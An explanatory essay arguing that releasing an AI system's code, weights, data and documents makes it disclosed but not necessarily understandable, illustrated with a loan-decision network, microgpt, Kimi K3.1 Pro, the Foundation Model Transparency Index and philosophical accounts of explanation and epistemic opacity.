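# Transparency and explainability: why access to an AI system's code and weights does not guarantee that it can be understood

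## What can be released: code, weights, data and documents

Regulators, researchers and the public want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be transparent and explainable. Definitions differ, but broadly, a system is transparent to an audience if information about it is available to them, and explainable if they can be given an account that lets them understand why it behaves as it does. Developers make systems transparent by releasing source code, weights (the numbers produced by training), training data, logs and documentation. People often assume that releasing these also makes a system explainable, and for some systems it does.

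Take a lender that decides on small loans by a handwritten rule:

1. Refuse anyone who has missed two or more payments in the past year.
2. Refuse anyone whose repayments would exceed a third of monthly income.
3. Approve everyone else.

Anyone who can read the rule can see the reason for each decision. A rejected applicant can find the line that applied and work out what would have changed the outcome, such as one fewer missed payment.

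The lender could instead use a neural network trained on the records of past borrowers. The program would consist of a short piece of code and a long table of numbers, called the weights. The code contains instructions to multiply, add and compare, and would look much the same in a network that recognises birdsong. No line of code sets a limit on missed payments, so if the network applies such a limit, or something like one, it is somewhere in the weights.

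### How a network computes, and where its weights come from

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers, and its basic unit is the neuron. Consider a neuron with two inputs, an applicant's monthly income in thousands of euros and the number of payments missed in the past year. Each input has a weight, say 0.5 for income and −1 for missed payments. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. For an applicant who earns 3,000 euros and has missed one payment, the sum is

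0.5 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 0.5

The neuron then compares the sum with a threshold, here zero. Its output, called its activation, is the sum if the sum is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. This applicant's activation is 0.5. Someone with the same income and two missed payments has a sum of −0.5, and so an activation of 0. If the lender approves every applicant with a positive activation, it will accept one missed payment at this income but not two.

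A reader can still follow a neuron like that, because each weight multiplies a named quantity, such as an income or a count of missed payments. Real networks have many neurons arranged in layers. The first layer receives the inputs, the next layer receives the first layer's activations, and so on until the last layer, whose activations are the answer. After the first layer, each weight multiplies another neuron's activation, and nobody assigned a meaning to that number.

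Training code, rather than a person, sets the weights. It usually starts from random weights and uses examples with known outcomes. Suppose the lender wants an activation of 1 for people who repay, and the applicant with one missed payment repaid in full. The neuron gave 0.5, which is 0.5 too low. The training code moves each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, by an amount proportional to the error and to the input that the weight multiplies. With a step size of 0.01, the weight on income rises by 0.01 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.015, to 0.515. The weight on missed payments rises by 0.01 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.005, to −0.995. The same applicant now produces an activation of 0.55, and the code moves on to the next example.

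This procedure is gradient descent. In a network with many layers, training uses calculus to work out how much each weight in the earlier layers contributed to the error, but the principle is still to repeat the same small correction. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, SE Gyges limits full understanding to the mathematics, the correction method and the training goal, which somebody had to write down, because gradient descent rather than a person filled in the details of the resulting network.

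Language models, the systems behind chatbots, process text in the same way. The code converts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable.

The smallest complete example is probably *microgpt*, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in February 2026. It is a single file of 200 lines of Python that both trains and runs a miniature language model, and Karpathy writes that "everything else is just efficiency." The resulting network has 4,192 weights. According to a university exercise built on the file, *DS 6042 · Lab 02* (2026), Karpathy trained the model on 32,033 first names so that it invents new ones letter by letter. Training adjusts the weights 1,000 times, using one name each time. During training, the loss (a measure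 of how badly the model predicts the next letter) falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37, according to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026). That is equivalent to going from blind guessing among 27 symbols to guessing among roughly 11.

So even in a toy model, the table of numbers is about twenty times as long as the code. In large models the ratio is far greater. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. There are 2.8 trillion of them, about 670 million times as many as in microgpt. At one weight per second, reading microgpt's weights would take 70 minutes, and reading Kimi K3.1 Pro's would take about 89,000 years. According to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* on the Chinese technology site ITHome, the files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, and the model uses about 104 billion of its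 weights at a time. The code of large models is also longer than microgpt's 200 lines, mostly because it has to spread the work over many machines, but it grows far more slowly than the number of weights.

### What each artifact contains

The architecture is the plan of a network. It specifies how many layers the network has, how many neurons are in each, and which neurons feed into which others. Inference code is the program that runs the finished model according to that plan. Someone who has both knows every operation the computer will perform and in what order, but almost nothing about what the answers will be. The Swiss language model Apertus illustrates how little the architecture determines. Its first version handled only text. Version 1.5 also takes images and audio and follows instructions more reliably, yet *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the architecture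 is unchanged. The team enlarged the vocabulary and trained the existing weights further.

Training code adds the goal, the correction rule and the sequence of stages. Developers can release it without releasing the weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of small design changes in language models, came with public training recipes and test results for 48 training runs whose weights the developers did not release. Outsiders can learn exactly how the developers made those models and how well the models scored, but they would have to train a model again to put a question to it.

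*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the basic numbers that define a model's behaviour. Together with the inference code, they determine what the model computes for any input, apart from the randomness that developers deliberately add when the model picks its words. Someone who has the weights can run the model privately on any number of inputs, record every activation as it produces an answer, or change a weight and observe the effect. This is far more access than a chat window offers. But the file identifies each number only by its position in a table, and doesn't record what the number does or which training examples shaped it.

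Training data fill part of that second gap. In September 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle research non-profit that publishes its models in full, reported on work the company Goodfire had done with Ai2's open post-training material, the examples that turn a predictor of text into an assistant. Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes, according to Ai2. This kind of tracing shows which examples gave the model a habit, but not what the model does with a particular question between reading it and replying. Training data can also be too large to read in full. The first version of Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens, so in practice people search the data or rely on somebody's summary of it.

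Logs and checkpoints record the history of a model's training. A log shows how the loss and other measurements changed, along with interruptions and changes of plan, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one moment. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which describes building a model with 120 billion weights, treats such records as a layer separate from the weights and the code because they establish how the developers produced the model "at a level finer than the code can express." The most thorough releases now let outsiders reconstruct that history. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of research language models, includes 386 saved training states and the order in which the model received its data, so anyone can regenerate the text used at any step. A researcher can therefore compare the weights before and after a stretch of training and know exactly what the model processed in between, although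 both sets of weights are still only tables of numbers.

Developers can also release documents. A model card is a short description of a model's intended uses, test results, known limits and the like, and a technical report covers the same ground at length. These are the only artifacts written for people to read, and the developer decides what they contain. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the official documentation of 41 model releases against 24 requirements about the main phase of training, including where the data came from, how the developer processed them and how much computing power the training used. No release met all 24. The 27 releases that offered little beyond weights met 5.19 on average, and the 14 that also provided code and data, or enough information to reproduce the model, met 16.07. Some of that gap results from the scoring method, since the availability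 of code and data helped to define the groups and also earned points.

Access to complete training data does not guarantee a useful description of it. In the audit, all 14 of the fuller releases gave outsiders what they needed to reconstruct the training data, but none met the requirement on which languages the data contained, and only three met the one on subject areas. Outsiders with enough storage and time would have had to work these out themselves. Documentation also does not reliably improve with time. When Islam and Zaman compared releases with their predecessors in the same family, the score fell in 11 of 24 cases and rose in only six. The report on Meta's first Llama model listed its data sources by name with the share of each, but the later Llama reports have no equivalent list.

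### Degrees of release

Developers choose which of these to release, so openness is a matter of degree. The table lists the main levels, with examples from models current in late 2026.

| Degree of release | What outsiders can do | What they lack | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access through an interface | Send inputs and read outputs | Weights, activations, training code, data | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) |
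| Open weights | Download, run, inspect and alter the model | Usually the training data and the full training code | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI), Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) |
| Fully open | Also examine the data and repeat the training | Often the computing power to do so | Apertus 1.5 (ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS), Olmicro (Ai2) |

The most capable models are mostly closed, though their lead is small. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, 问舟 reports a score of 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models still trail open-weight models and are becoming rarer as development grows more expensive.

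Calling a model "open" does not specify how much of it has been released. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, note that people frequently equate open AI with open weights, although weights alone do not let anyone reproduce a model. The most influential definition of open-source AI comes from the Open Source Initiative, which has long set the standard for ordinary software. The definition requires that users be free to use, study, modify and share the system, but it accepts "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data in place of the data. Few developers provide even this information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires.

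Apertus 1.5 is about as open as any current release. Its developers published two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, along with the checkpoints from each stage of post-training, fourteen main code repositories, and a list of every dataset they used, all available for download. They also published the charter of principles that guided the final stages of training, because they believe openness should extend to a model's values. Xu and colleagues write that every claim in their report can "be traced to released artifacts."

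Tracing the claims costs less than repeating the work, which few readers could afford at this scale. Ai2 designed its Olmicro models, released on 30 November 2026, partly to address this. They range from 275 million to 2.7 billion weights and come with 1,707 checkpoints, the training data and the code. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the main training phase of the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight specialised processors. The largest needs sixteen such machines for about a week. A university department could train the smallest model and check whether the published recipe yields the published model.

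Suppose the lender released its network this fully. A rejected applicant could obtain the code the lender ran, all the weights, the records of past borrowers used to train the network, the training log and a report on the whole project. The applicant could enter the same application again and get the same refusal. From which of these materials, if any, could the applicant learn why the model gave that answer?

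## Transparency: what disclosure means and what it makes possible

The rejected applicant now has everything the lender could release, so the lender's network is transparent if "transparent" means disclosed. But "transparent" can also mean that a person can understand the model without a separate explanation. The network probably isn't transparent in that sense, because the applicant still has only a table of numbers.

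Researchers use both meanings. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, treats transparency as public access to information. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) associates it with understanding how a model works. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the degree to which AI systems are "visible and understandable", which covers both meanings.

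The confusion probably comes from the metaphor. Larsson and Heintz (2020) point out in *Transparency in artificial intelligence* that people habitually talk about understanding as if it were seeing: an argument is clear, a newcomer is in the dark, a machine is a black box. But looking at a file of weights doesn't tell you how the system works in the way that looking through a window tells you what is on the other side, and Larsson and Heintz warn that the link between transparency and knowledge can mislead. The ambiguity matters in practice because almost everyone favours transparency, and an organisation can sign up to it as a principle without settling which meaning it has accepted. Larsson and Heintz cite a count of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in which transparency was the most common principle.

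The phrase "transparent but not explainable" makes sense only if "transparent" means disclosed. If it means understandable as it stands, the phrase contradicts itself, because a person who understands a model such as the handwritten loan rule can explain any refusal by pointing to a line of it. With the first meaning, a system could be transparent but not explainable, and people have to examine actual systems to find out whether any are. If people could read a table of weights the way they read the loan rule, every fully disclosed network would be explainable, and the claim that access does not guarantee understanding would be false.

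The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, avoids the problem by defining transparency and explainability separately. Transparency covers disclosing that an AI system is in use, what it is for and roughly how it works. It also covers authorised parties' ability to inspect the system and verify how the developer built it. Explainability is the ability to give an understandable reason for an output, including the main factors behind it. The report lists the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, among its references for both definitions.

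Stanford HAI illustrates transparency with a hypothetical city that uses a model to decide which inspections to carry out first. The city publishes a plain description of the training method, documents its data sources and keeps its training scripts and logs so that auditors can repeat the training. It could do all this and still be unable to tell a landlord why the model put one building ahead of another. The example for explainability is a fraud detector that shows investigators the main factors behind each alert and gives merchants the reason it flagged a transaction and the steps they can take in response.

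The related term interpretability often appears alongside these terms. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of research on the origins of language models' data, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) use it for the extent to which people can directly understand a model's internals. They reserve explainability for active methods of producing reasons that people can follow. Their use of interpretability is therefore close to what Lipton calls transparency.

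### Models a person can understand as they stand

Lipton distinguishes three properties that could make a model understandable as it stands. Simulatability concerns the whole model, decomposability concerns its parts, and algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure used to train it.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the weights and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. The loan rule passes easily. For other models, the answer depends on whether the whole model has to be small or only the calculation for a single output. A decision tree, for example, is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. A tree that asks each applicant 20 questions takes a minute or two to follow, but it can have more than a million endpoints, too many for anyone to keep in mind. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human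 abilities are limited enough that the disagreement can span only a few orders of magnitude. On this view, no type of model is inherently transparent, and a very long list of rules or a very deep tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

Being able to carry out a calculation is also a fairly weak kind of understanding. In a little over an hour, a patient person could do all the multiplications that Karpathy's microgpt needs to produce one letter of a name. That person would have reproduced the network's computation exactly and might have no idea why it favoured an "a" over an "e". (What would count as having an idea is the subject of the next section.)

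A model is decomposable if every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Lipton's examples include a decision tree node that represents all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The two-input neuron in the loan example is decomposable, but the later layers of a network generally are not, because their weights multiply activations rather than named quantities. Models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs are not decomposable either, even if they are simple.

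Even weights with an obvious meaning can mislead. Lipton notes that a model may link vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include indicators of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Some invented figures show how this happens:

| | Flu among the vaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older people | 160 of 800 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
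| Younger people | 4 of 200 (2%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Everyone | 164 of 1,000 (16.4%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The vaccine lowers the risk in both age groups. But most of the vaccinated people are old, and old people catch flu more often, so flu is more common among vaccinated people than unvaccinated people overall. A model that receives only vaccination status will learn a positive weight for it, while a model that also receives age will learn a negative one. Each weight is easy to read and correctly describes a pattern in the data, but a reader who saw only the positive one might conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

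Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which only adds up weighted inputs, researchers can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even for data they haven't seen yet. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could give such a guarantee for deep neural networks. But a linear model with 50,000 inputs could come with this guarantee and still be too complex for anyone to follow. So a model can be "transparent but not explainable" if transparent means only that its training procedure is well understood, but the phrase is a contradiction if transparent means that a person can grasp the whole model.

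Later authors have kept Lipton's three terms but changed what they cover. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, treats them as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Under Lipton's definitions, a model can be simulatable without being decomposable. For example, a scorecard with three inputs labelled only A, B and C takes seconds to work through, but its parts mean nothing to the reader. The nesting works in the survey because its definition of simulatability is stricter, also requiring that a person can reason about the model as a whole.

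*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) makes a larger change. It credits Lipton for the three terms, but describes a model as algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is "fully open and can be scrutinized." Any network with published code and weights seems to qualify, including networks that fail Lipton's version of the test. This definition brings the disclosure meaning of transparency back into a list of properties that were supposed to make models understandable.

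A model that fails all of these tests is opaque as it stands, but it may still be explainable. Lipton observes that humans fail them too, yet explain their decisions in words. A post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact, might similarly explain a network's decisions, though it may not be accurate.

### Which causes of opacity disclosure removes

If a system is opaque to someone, the remedy depends on the cause. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine thinks*, about systems such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring, distinguishes three causes. A company or state may keep the system secret, the audience may lack the technical skill to follow it, or the opacity may come from how machine learning works at the scale that makes it useful.

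Disclosure removes secrecy, at least for the people who receive the information, but it also has drawbacks, and there can be good reasons to keep a system secret. Besides trade secrets, Larsson and Heintz mention the risk that people will game a system once they know how it works. Credit scoring is an example. According to Lipton, FICO, the company behind a widely used American credit score, trains its models with logistic regression, a relatively simple method, and cites interpretability as a reason. Borrowers have learned that they can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits without spending more. This can raise their score without making them any more likely to repay, which makes the score a less accurate predictor of repayment.

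Disclosure does little for people who lack technical skill. A loan applicant who cannot read code gains nothing directly from the lender's repository and would have to learn to read it or find someone who can. Larsson and Heintz take up the idea of a "critical audience": disclosure produces accountability only if some recipients can examine the information.

The survey that Smith, Chopra and colleagues ran between October 2025 and April 2026 suggests that current disclosure mostly suits people with technical skills. They questioned 250 people who use generative AI, 94 who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. Among the builders, 53% said that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 49% of the policymakers and 28% of the users. All three groups connected transparency mainly with accuracy and privacy, so the difference doesn't seem to come from disagreement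 about what it is. The survey measured satisfaction rather than understanding, and the researchers found many of the policymakers through personal contacts, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But the gap between builders and users is large, and it's what one would expect if technical people mostly decide what to publish.

Publishing more can even leave such an audience understanding less. Larsson and Heintz cite research in which transparency produced opacity, either accidentally or deliberately. If a lender answers a complaint with several gigabytes of weights, the applicant learns less than from the reply "you missed two payments", even though the lender has disclosed far more.

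That leaves the opacity that comes from machine learning itself. Larsson and Heintz discuss discrimination as an example. Programmers rarely intend their code to discriminate. Unfair results tend to emerge when the code is combined with training data, so reviewing the code is very unlikely to reveal them. If the lender's network refuses applicants from one district unusually often, publishing its weights along with the code makes the cause public but does not identify it.

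The staff of AI companies are a useful test case because they face only this last cause. Engineers at OpenAI who work on GPT-6 Astra can access its weights, data and logs and have the skills to examine them. If they cannot explain one of its answers, the cause is neither secrecy nor a lack of training, and publishing the same files would not give outsiders the explanation either. This kind of opacity is still partly a choice. The lender did not have to replace a rule that everyone could read with a network, and it can at least disclose why it did so and what evidence convinced it that the network was good enough.

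### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most detailed attempt to measure disclosure by AI companies. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT published the third and latest edition in December 2025. It scores 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each item of information a company adequately discloses about its flagship model and its own practices. Thirty-four items concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and cost. Thirty concern the model and its release, including its architecture, test results and risks. The other 36 concern what happens after release, from the number of users to the protection of whistleblowers.

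Wan and colleagues invited 23 companies to take part, and seven submitted reports about themselves. The team compiled reports on another six from public sources. Two people independently scored every item for every company and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. The results therefore partly reflect how much effort a company put into dealing with the Index, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

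The average score was about 41. In 2024 it was 58, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the team rewrote the criteria and kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, explains that the team deliberately set stricter standards for several items. Still, some of the decline reflected reduced disclosure. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

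The scores below are grouped by whether each company had released the weights of its flagship model as of May 2025, when Mistral's flagship was still closed. Stanford HAI lists the scores in full.

| Open weights | Score | Closed weights | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 95 | Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Anthropic | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Google | 41 |
| Meta | 31 | Amazon | 39 |
| Alibaba | 26 | OpenAI | 35 |
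| | | Mistral | 18 |
| | | Midjourney | 14 |
| | | xAI | 14 |
| **Average** | **50** | **Average** | **35** |

The open developers have the higher average only because of IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three, whose open models were arguably the most prominent at the time, average 30, which is below the closed group. The median open developer scored 32 and the median closed developer 37. There are too few companies to generalise much from either comparison. The table does show that a company can release its weights and disclose little else, as Alibaba did, or keep its weights private and disclose a great deal, as Writer did.

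Releasing the weights earns a company one point directly. It also tends to reveal the architecture, and the open developers did well on basic information about their models, where Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored nothing. But a file of weights contains no record of where the data came from, how much electricity the training used or who uses the model now, so a company has to publish those facts separately. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each disclosed the size of their training data but met none of the other four items on its properties and none of the items on usage.

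Developers generally disclose the least about their training data. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the Index team, only IBM described its data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, and only IBM gave third parties such as auditors access to them. The *AI Index Report 2026* describes a separate ranking of individual models by openness, in which only K2 Think and Ai2's Olmo 3 32B Think earned any points for disclosing the data from the main phase of training. It also reports that companies released over 90% of their notable models in 2025 without the training code.

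None of the 100 items covers whether anybody can explain why a model gives a particular answer. The closest item is about whether users can see the intermediate text that some models write before they reply, which is again about access. IBM estimated the cost of one of its Granite 3 models at 10 million dollars: 4 million for processing data, 2 million for finding good training settings, 2 million for the final pre-training run and 2 million for post-training. Investors and regulators can use such figures, and hardly any other company provides them. But IBM's 95 points reflect how much it discloses, and the reasons for Granite's answers could still be as obscure as those for any other model's.

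### What outsiders can do with disclosed information

Much of what people want from disclosure doesn't require them to understand the weights. For example, people may suspect that the lender's network treats one district unfairly. An investigator who has the weights can run every past application twice, changing only the applicant's district, and count how many decisions change. This would show whether the district matters, and how much, even if nobody knows where in the network the effect arises. The investigator could do the same through an online form, but only for as long as the lender allowed it, and the lender could change the network halfway through.

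Open training data let outsiders check a developer's test results. A high score may reflect memory rather than ability if the test questions were in the model's training data. Researchers call this train-test overlap, and none of the 13 companies in the Index adequately disclosed it. When the training data are public, anyone with enough computing power can search them for the test questions without waiting for the company.

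Records about the data can also explain a pattern that would be dangerous if misread. Lipton describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and gave those with asthma a lower risk. In the training data they did die less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given these patients less of the care that had protected them. Someone who inspects the model can find that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but to learn why, they need to know how doctors treated the patients, which the weights don't record.

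Researchers who have both a model's weights and its training data can try to trace an answer back to its origins. They need both because the weights contain no record of the documents that shaped them. Hohensinner and colleagues, who reviewed 95 publications on this and related subjects, conclude that researchers can attempt this tracing only if the developer has fully disclosed the weights and their sources.

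The simplest kind of tracing is a text search. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty, a researcher can search the training data for long sequences of words from the answer, and may find the same mistake on a web page. Searching so much data quickly requires an index prepared in advance. A match proves that the mistake was in the data, but not that this page caused the answer, because the model may have picked up the error elsewhere or arrived at it by combining other sources. A firmer test would be to retrain the model without the page and see whether the mistake disappears, but this requires the training code and a large budget. Even without that test, the match is useful because the developer can correct or remove the page before training the next model.

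Disclosure also lets people hold companies to their promises. Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 late, and British lawmakers questioned the delay because the company had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Outsiders could notice both lapses because they knew what the companies had promised or published before.

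Some checks don't require publishing the model. A lender that wants to keep its network secret can compute a hash of the weights file, a short string of characters that in practice changes whenever the file changes, and publish only that string before it starts taking applications. If an applicant later complains, the lender can show the file to an independent expert in confidence. The expert recomputes the hash to confirm that the file is the same one, then reruns the applicant's case and a sample of others to check that the results match the recorded decisions. Cryptographers can also construct zero-knowledge proofs, which demonstrate that a committed model produced a given output without revealing the model to anyone, although larger networks require more computation. Either method could assure the applicant that the lender had used the same network for everyone, but neither would reveal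 the weights or explain the refusal.

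## Explanation and understanding: when information becomes comprehensible

The lender has disclosed everything it can, and the applicant still wants to know why it refused. What counts as a reason depends on what the applicant is asking. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of research on how people explain things to each other, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. By that definition, the table of weights is not an explanation on its own, because it doesn't answer anyone's question. A complete list of the decision's causes wouldn't be an explanation either. Miller calls producing such a list causal attribution, and thinks most laypeople could not interpret one, however the system presented it.

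People seldom want to know why something happened, full stop. They want to know why it happened rather than something else, usually the thing they expected, and they often leave the alternative unsaid. Philosophers call the event the fact and the alternative the foil. Suppose the lender still used its handwritten rule, and refused someone who had missed two payments in the past year. "Why did you refuse me?" could then mean several things:

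- Why did you refuse me rather than approve me? Because the applicant missed two payments.
- Why did you refuse me when you approved my neighbour, who also missed two payments? The same answer is useless here, since it is true of both people. Perhaps the neighbour missed them more than a year ago.
- Why did you refuse me when you approved me last year? Because at that time the applicant had missed only one.

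A foil makes explaining easier. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote about interpretability) argued that a contrastive answer needs to give only the difference between two cases. To explain in full why the rule approved someone, the lender would have to mention both their payment record and the size of their repayments, but it could explain a refusal by mentioning just a condition the applicant failed.

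A decision still usually has more causes than people want to hear about. The applicant may have missed the payments after losing a job because a factory closed, and so on. Miller reports that people pick one or two causes and treat them as the explanation, and that cognitive biases influence which ones they pick. They also prefer causes to statistics. "People in your income band often default" is a poor answer unless the lender also explains why they default.

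A machine that explains itself is hard to build because it has to identify the foil, the alternative outcome a person has in mind, and people often don't state it. If the machine defaults to the question "why a refusal rather than no refusal?", it has to list every cause, which is the kind of answer people find least useful.

### Who is asking

The applicant is also not the only person with questions about the lender's network. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, happens to use a loan system as an example too, and sorts the questions into four kinds. What-questions ask which outputs the system gives for which inputs. Why-questions ask which features of the world those outputs track, and how-questions ask what happens in between. Where-questions ask which physical parts do the work, and mostly interest hardware engineers. The other three come up all over the bank:

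| Who asks | Kind of question | What would answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clerk who enters the data | What | Dates of birth go in as year, month, day |
| Employee who makes the decision | Why | A risk score of 0.794 indicates a fairly high risk of not being repaid |
| Applicant | Why | A low income contributed to the refusal |
| Regulator | Why | The system has (or hasn't) learned to treat a foreign birthplace as a risk |
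| Engineer who has to fix it | How | The system sorts applicants into certain categories before it scores them |

None of these answers is a list of weights. According to Zednik, even the engineer rarely benefits from knowing individual weights, because they interact in complicated ways and it is often impossible to predict whether changing one will alter everything or nothing noticeable. An engineer would learn more from knowing that the network had formed a category roughly corresponding to "foolhardy" and had put an applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme into it.

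Zednik argues that people answer the why-questions more by looking at the world outside the machine than by looking inside it, which I wouldn't have expected from the phrase "black box".

In an old and probably apocryphal story, a network is trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks, but all the photographs of friendly tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of enemy tanks on cloudy days, so the network learns to recognise the weather instead. A soldier can understand this explanation of the network's answers without knowing anything about its weights, but discovering it may well require access to them. One common technique uses a network's weights and activations to highlight the parts of a picture that contributed most to the answer, and in this case it would probably highlight the sky.

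### What understanding lets a person do

People can find an explanation satisfying and learn nothing from it, so explanations need a practical test. Here, someone understands a system if they can predict what it will do, answer what-if questions about it, and notice and correct its mistakes. This is close to the view of the psychologist Fritz Heider, whom Miller cites, that people look for explanations to build a stable picture of someone or something, which they can use for prediction and control.

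A person who knows the handwritten loan rule can work out what would have changed the decision on their own application, predict the decision on a friend's, and see that the rule will wrongly refuse someone whose two missed payments were caused by a bank error.

With more complicated systems, an explanation may help with one of these tasks and not another. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) compared types of explanation in studies with simulated users. Explanations that most accurately reflected the model were best for detecting whether it relied on a forbidden input, because they showed even a small dependence. Robust explanations, which stay much the same for similar cases, were best for working out what the model would do if an input changed. Short explanations that mentioned few factors were best for predicting the model's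 output under time pressure.

Prediction is the easiest ability to score. Researchers show people an explanation, ask them to guess the model's outputs, and count the correct guesses. Some now use language models instead of people, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these stand-ins can bypass the explanations. A capable language model asked to guess whether another model will label a film review as positive can read the review and guess correctly without using the explanation, so a high score would reveal little about whether the explanation helped.

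### Two philosophical tests of an open model

Philosophers of science faced a similar problem before language models existed, because scientists relied on computer simulations that nobody could check by hand. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) offers a definition that many later writers on AI have borrowed. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

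Under this definition, opacity is relative to a person and a time, so a system can be opaque to an applicant but not to an engineer, or opaque this year but not next. It also depends on which elements are relevant. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to be relevant.

Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Suppose X is an engineer at Moonshot AI, the company that made the model, and the relevant elements are the individual multiplications. The model uses about 104 billion weights to produce each token, so at one multiplication per second the engineer would need about 3,300 years to check a single token. The engineer could look up any one multiplication but could never know them all, so the process is essentially opaque to any human.

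But the multiplications may be the wrong elements. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody would know how to find the turbulence or temperature in it. If the relevant elements of Kimi's answer are more like temperature than molecules (say, that the model treated a question as a joke), knowing every multiplication would not be enough and might not be necessary. The engineer doesn't know these elements now, because the file of weights doesn't label them. Whether anyone could learn them is an open research question, which the definition doesn't settle.

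Philosophers also disagree about how strictly to apply the definition of opacity. As written, it makes a process opaque to anyone who doesn't know every relevant element. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* argues that opacity comes in degrees. This fits the engineer's situation better, since someone who knows half of what matters is better off than someone who knows none of it. Zednik reads "impossible" as a practical limit set by time, money and computing power, so better tools can reduce the range of systems that are essentially opaque.

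Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, thinks that being able to follow each step is the wrong goal. As with microgpt, someone who checked every step might still not see how the steps combine to produce the result. Creel instead divides transparency by what a person knows:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
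- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

Transparency in Creel's sense is therefore something a person has, and it is closer to understanding than to disclosure. This makes it a useful way to check what the release of Kimi's weights achieved.

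Run transparency benefits most from access to code and weights, because someone who runs the model privately can record everything about the run, including the software version and the random choices. Problems can arise during a run that studying the algorithm would not reveal. Creel gives the example of telescopes on high-altitude balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data.

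Structural transparency also improves, but only to a limited extent. An engineer can read the code that runs the model and see how each layer feeds the next. For an ordinary program, such a map of the parts would explain much of how it works. But a neural network has a huge number of tiny, simple parts, and Creel considers a map of them insufficient because it doesn't show how much each neuron contributed to a result, or why.

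That leaves functional transparency. Creel notes that machine learning involves at least two algorithms. One is the training procedure, which people wrote and can describe. The other is the procedure the network learned, and nobody can write down its rules in full for a model like Kimi. The applicant mainly wants to know why the lender's network refused the loan. That is a question about the learned procedure, which releasing the weights does the least to explain.

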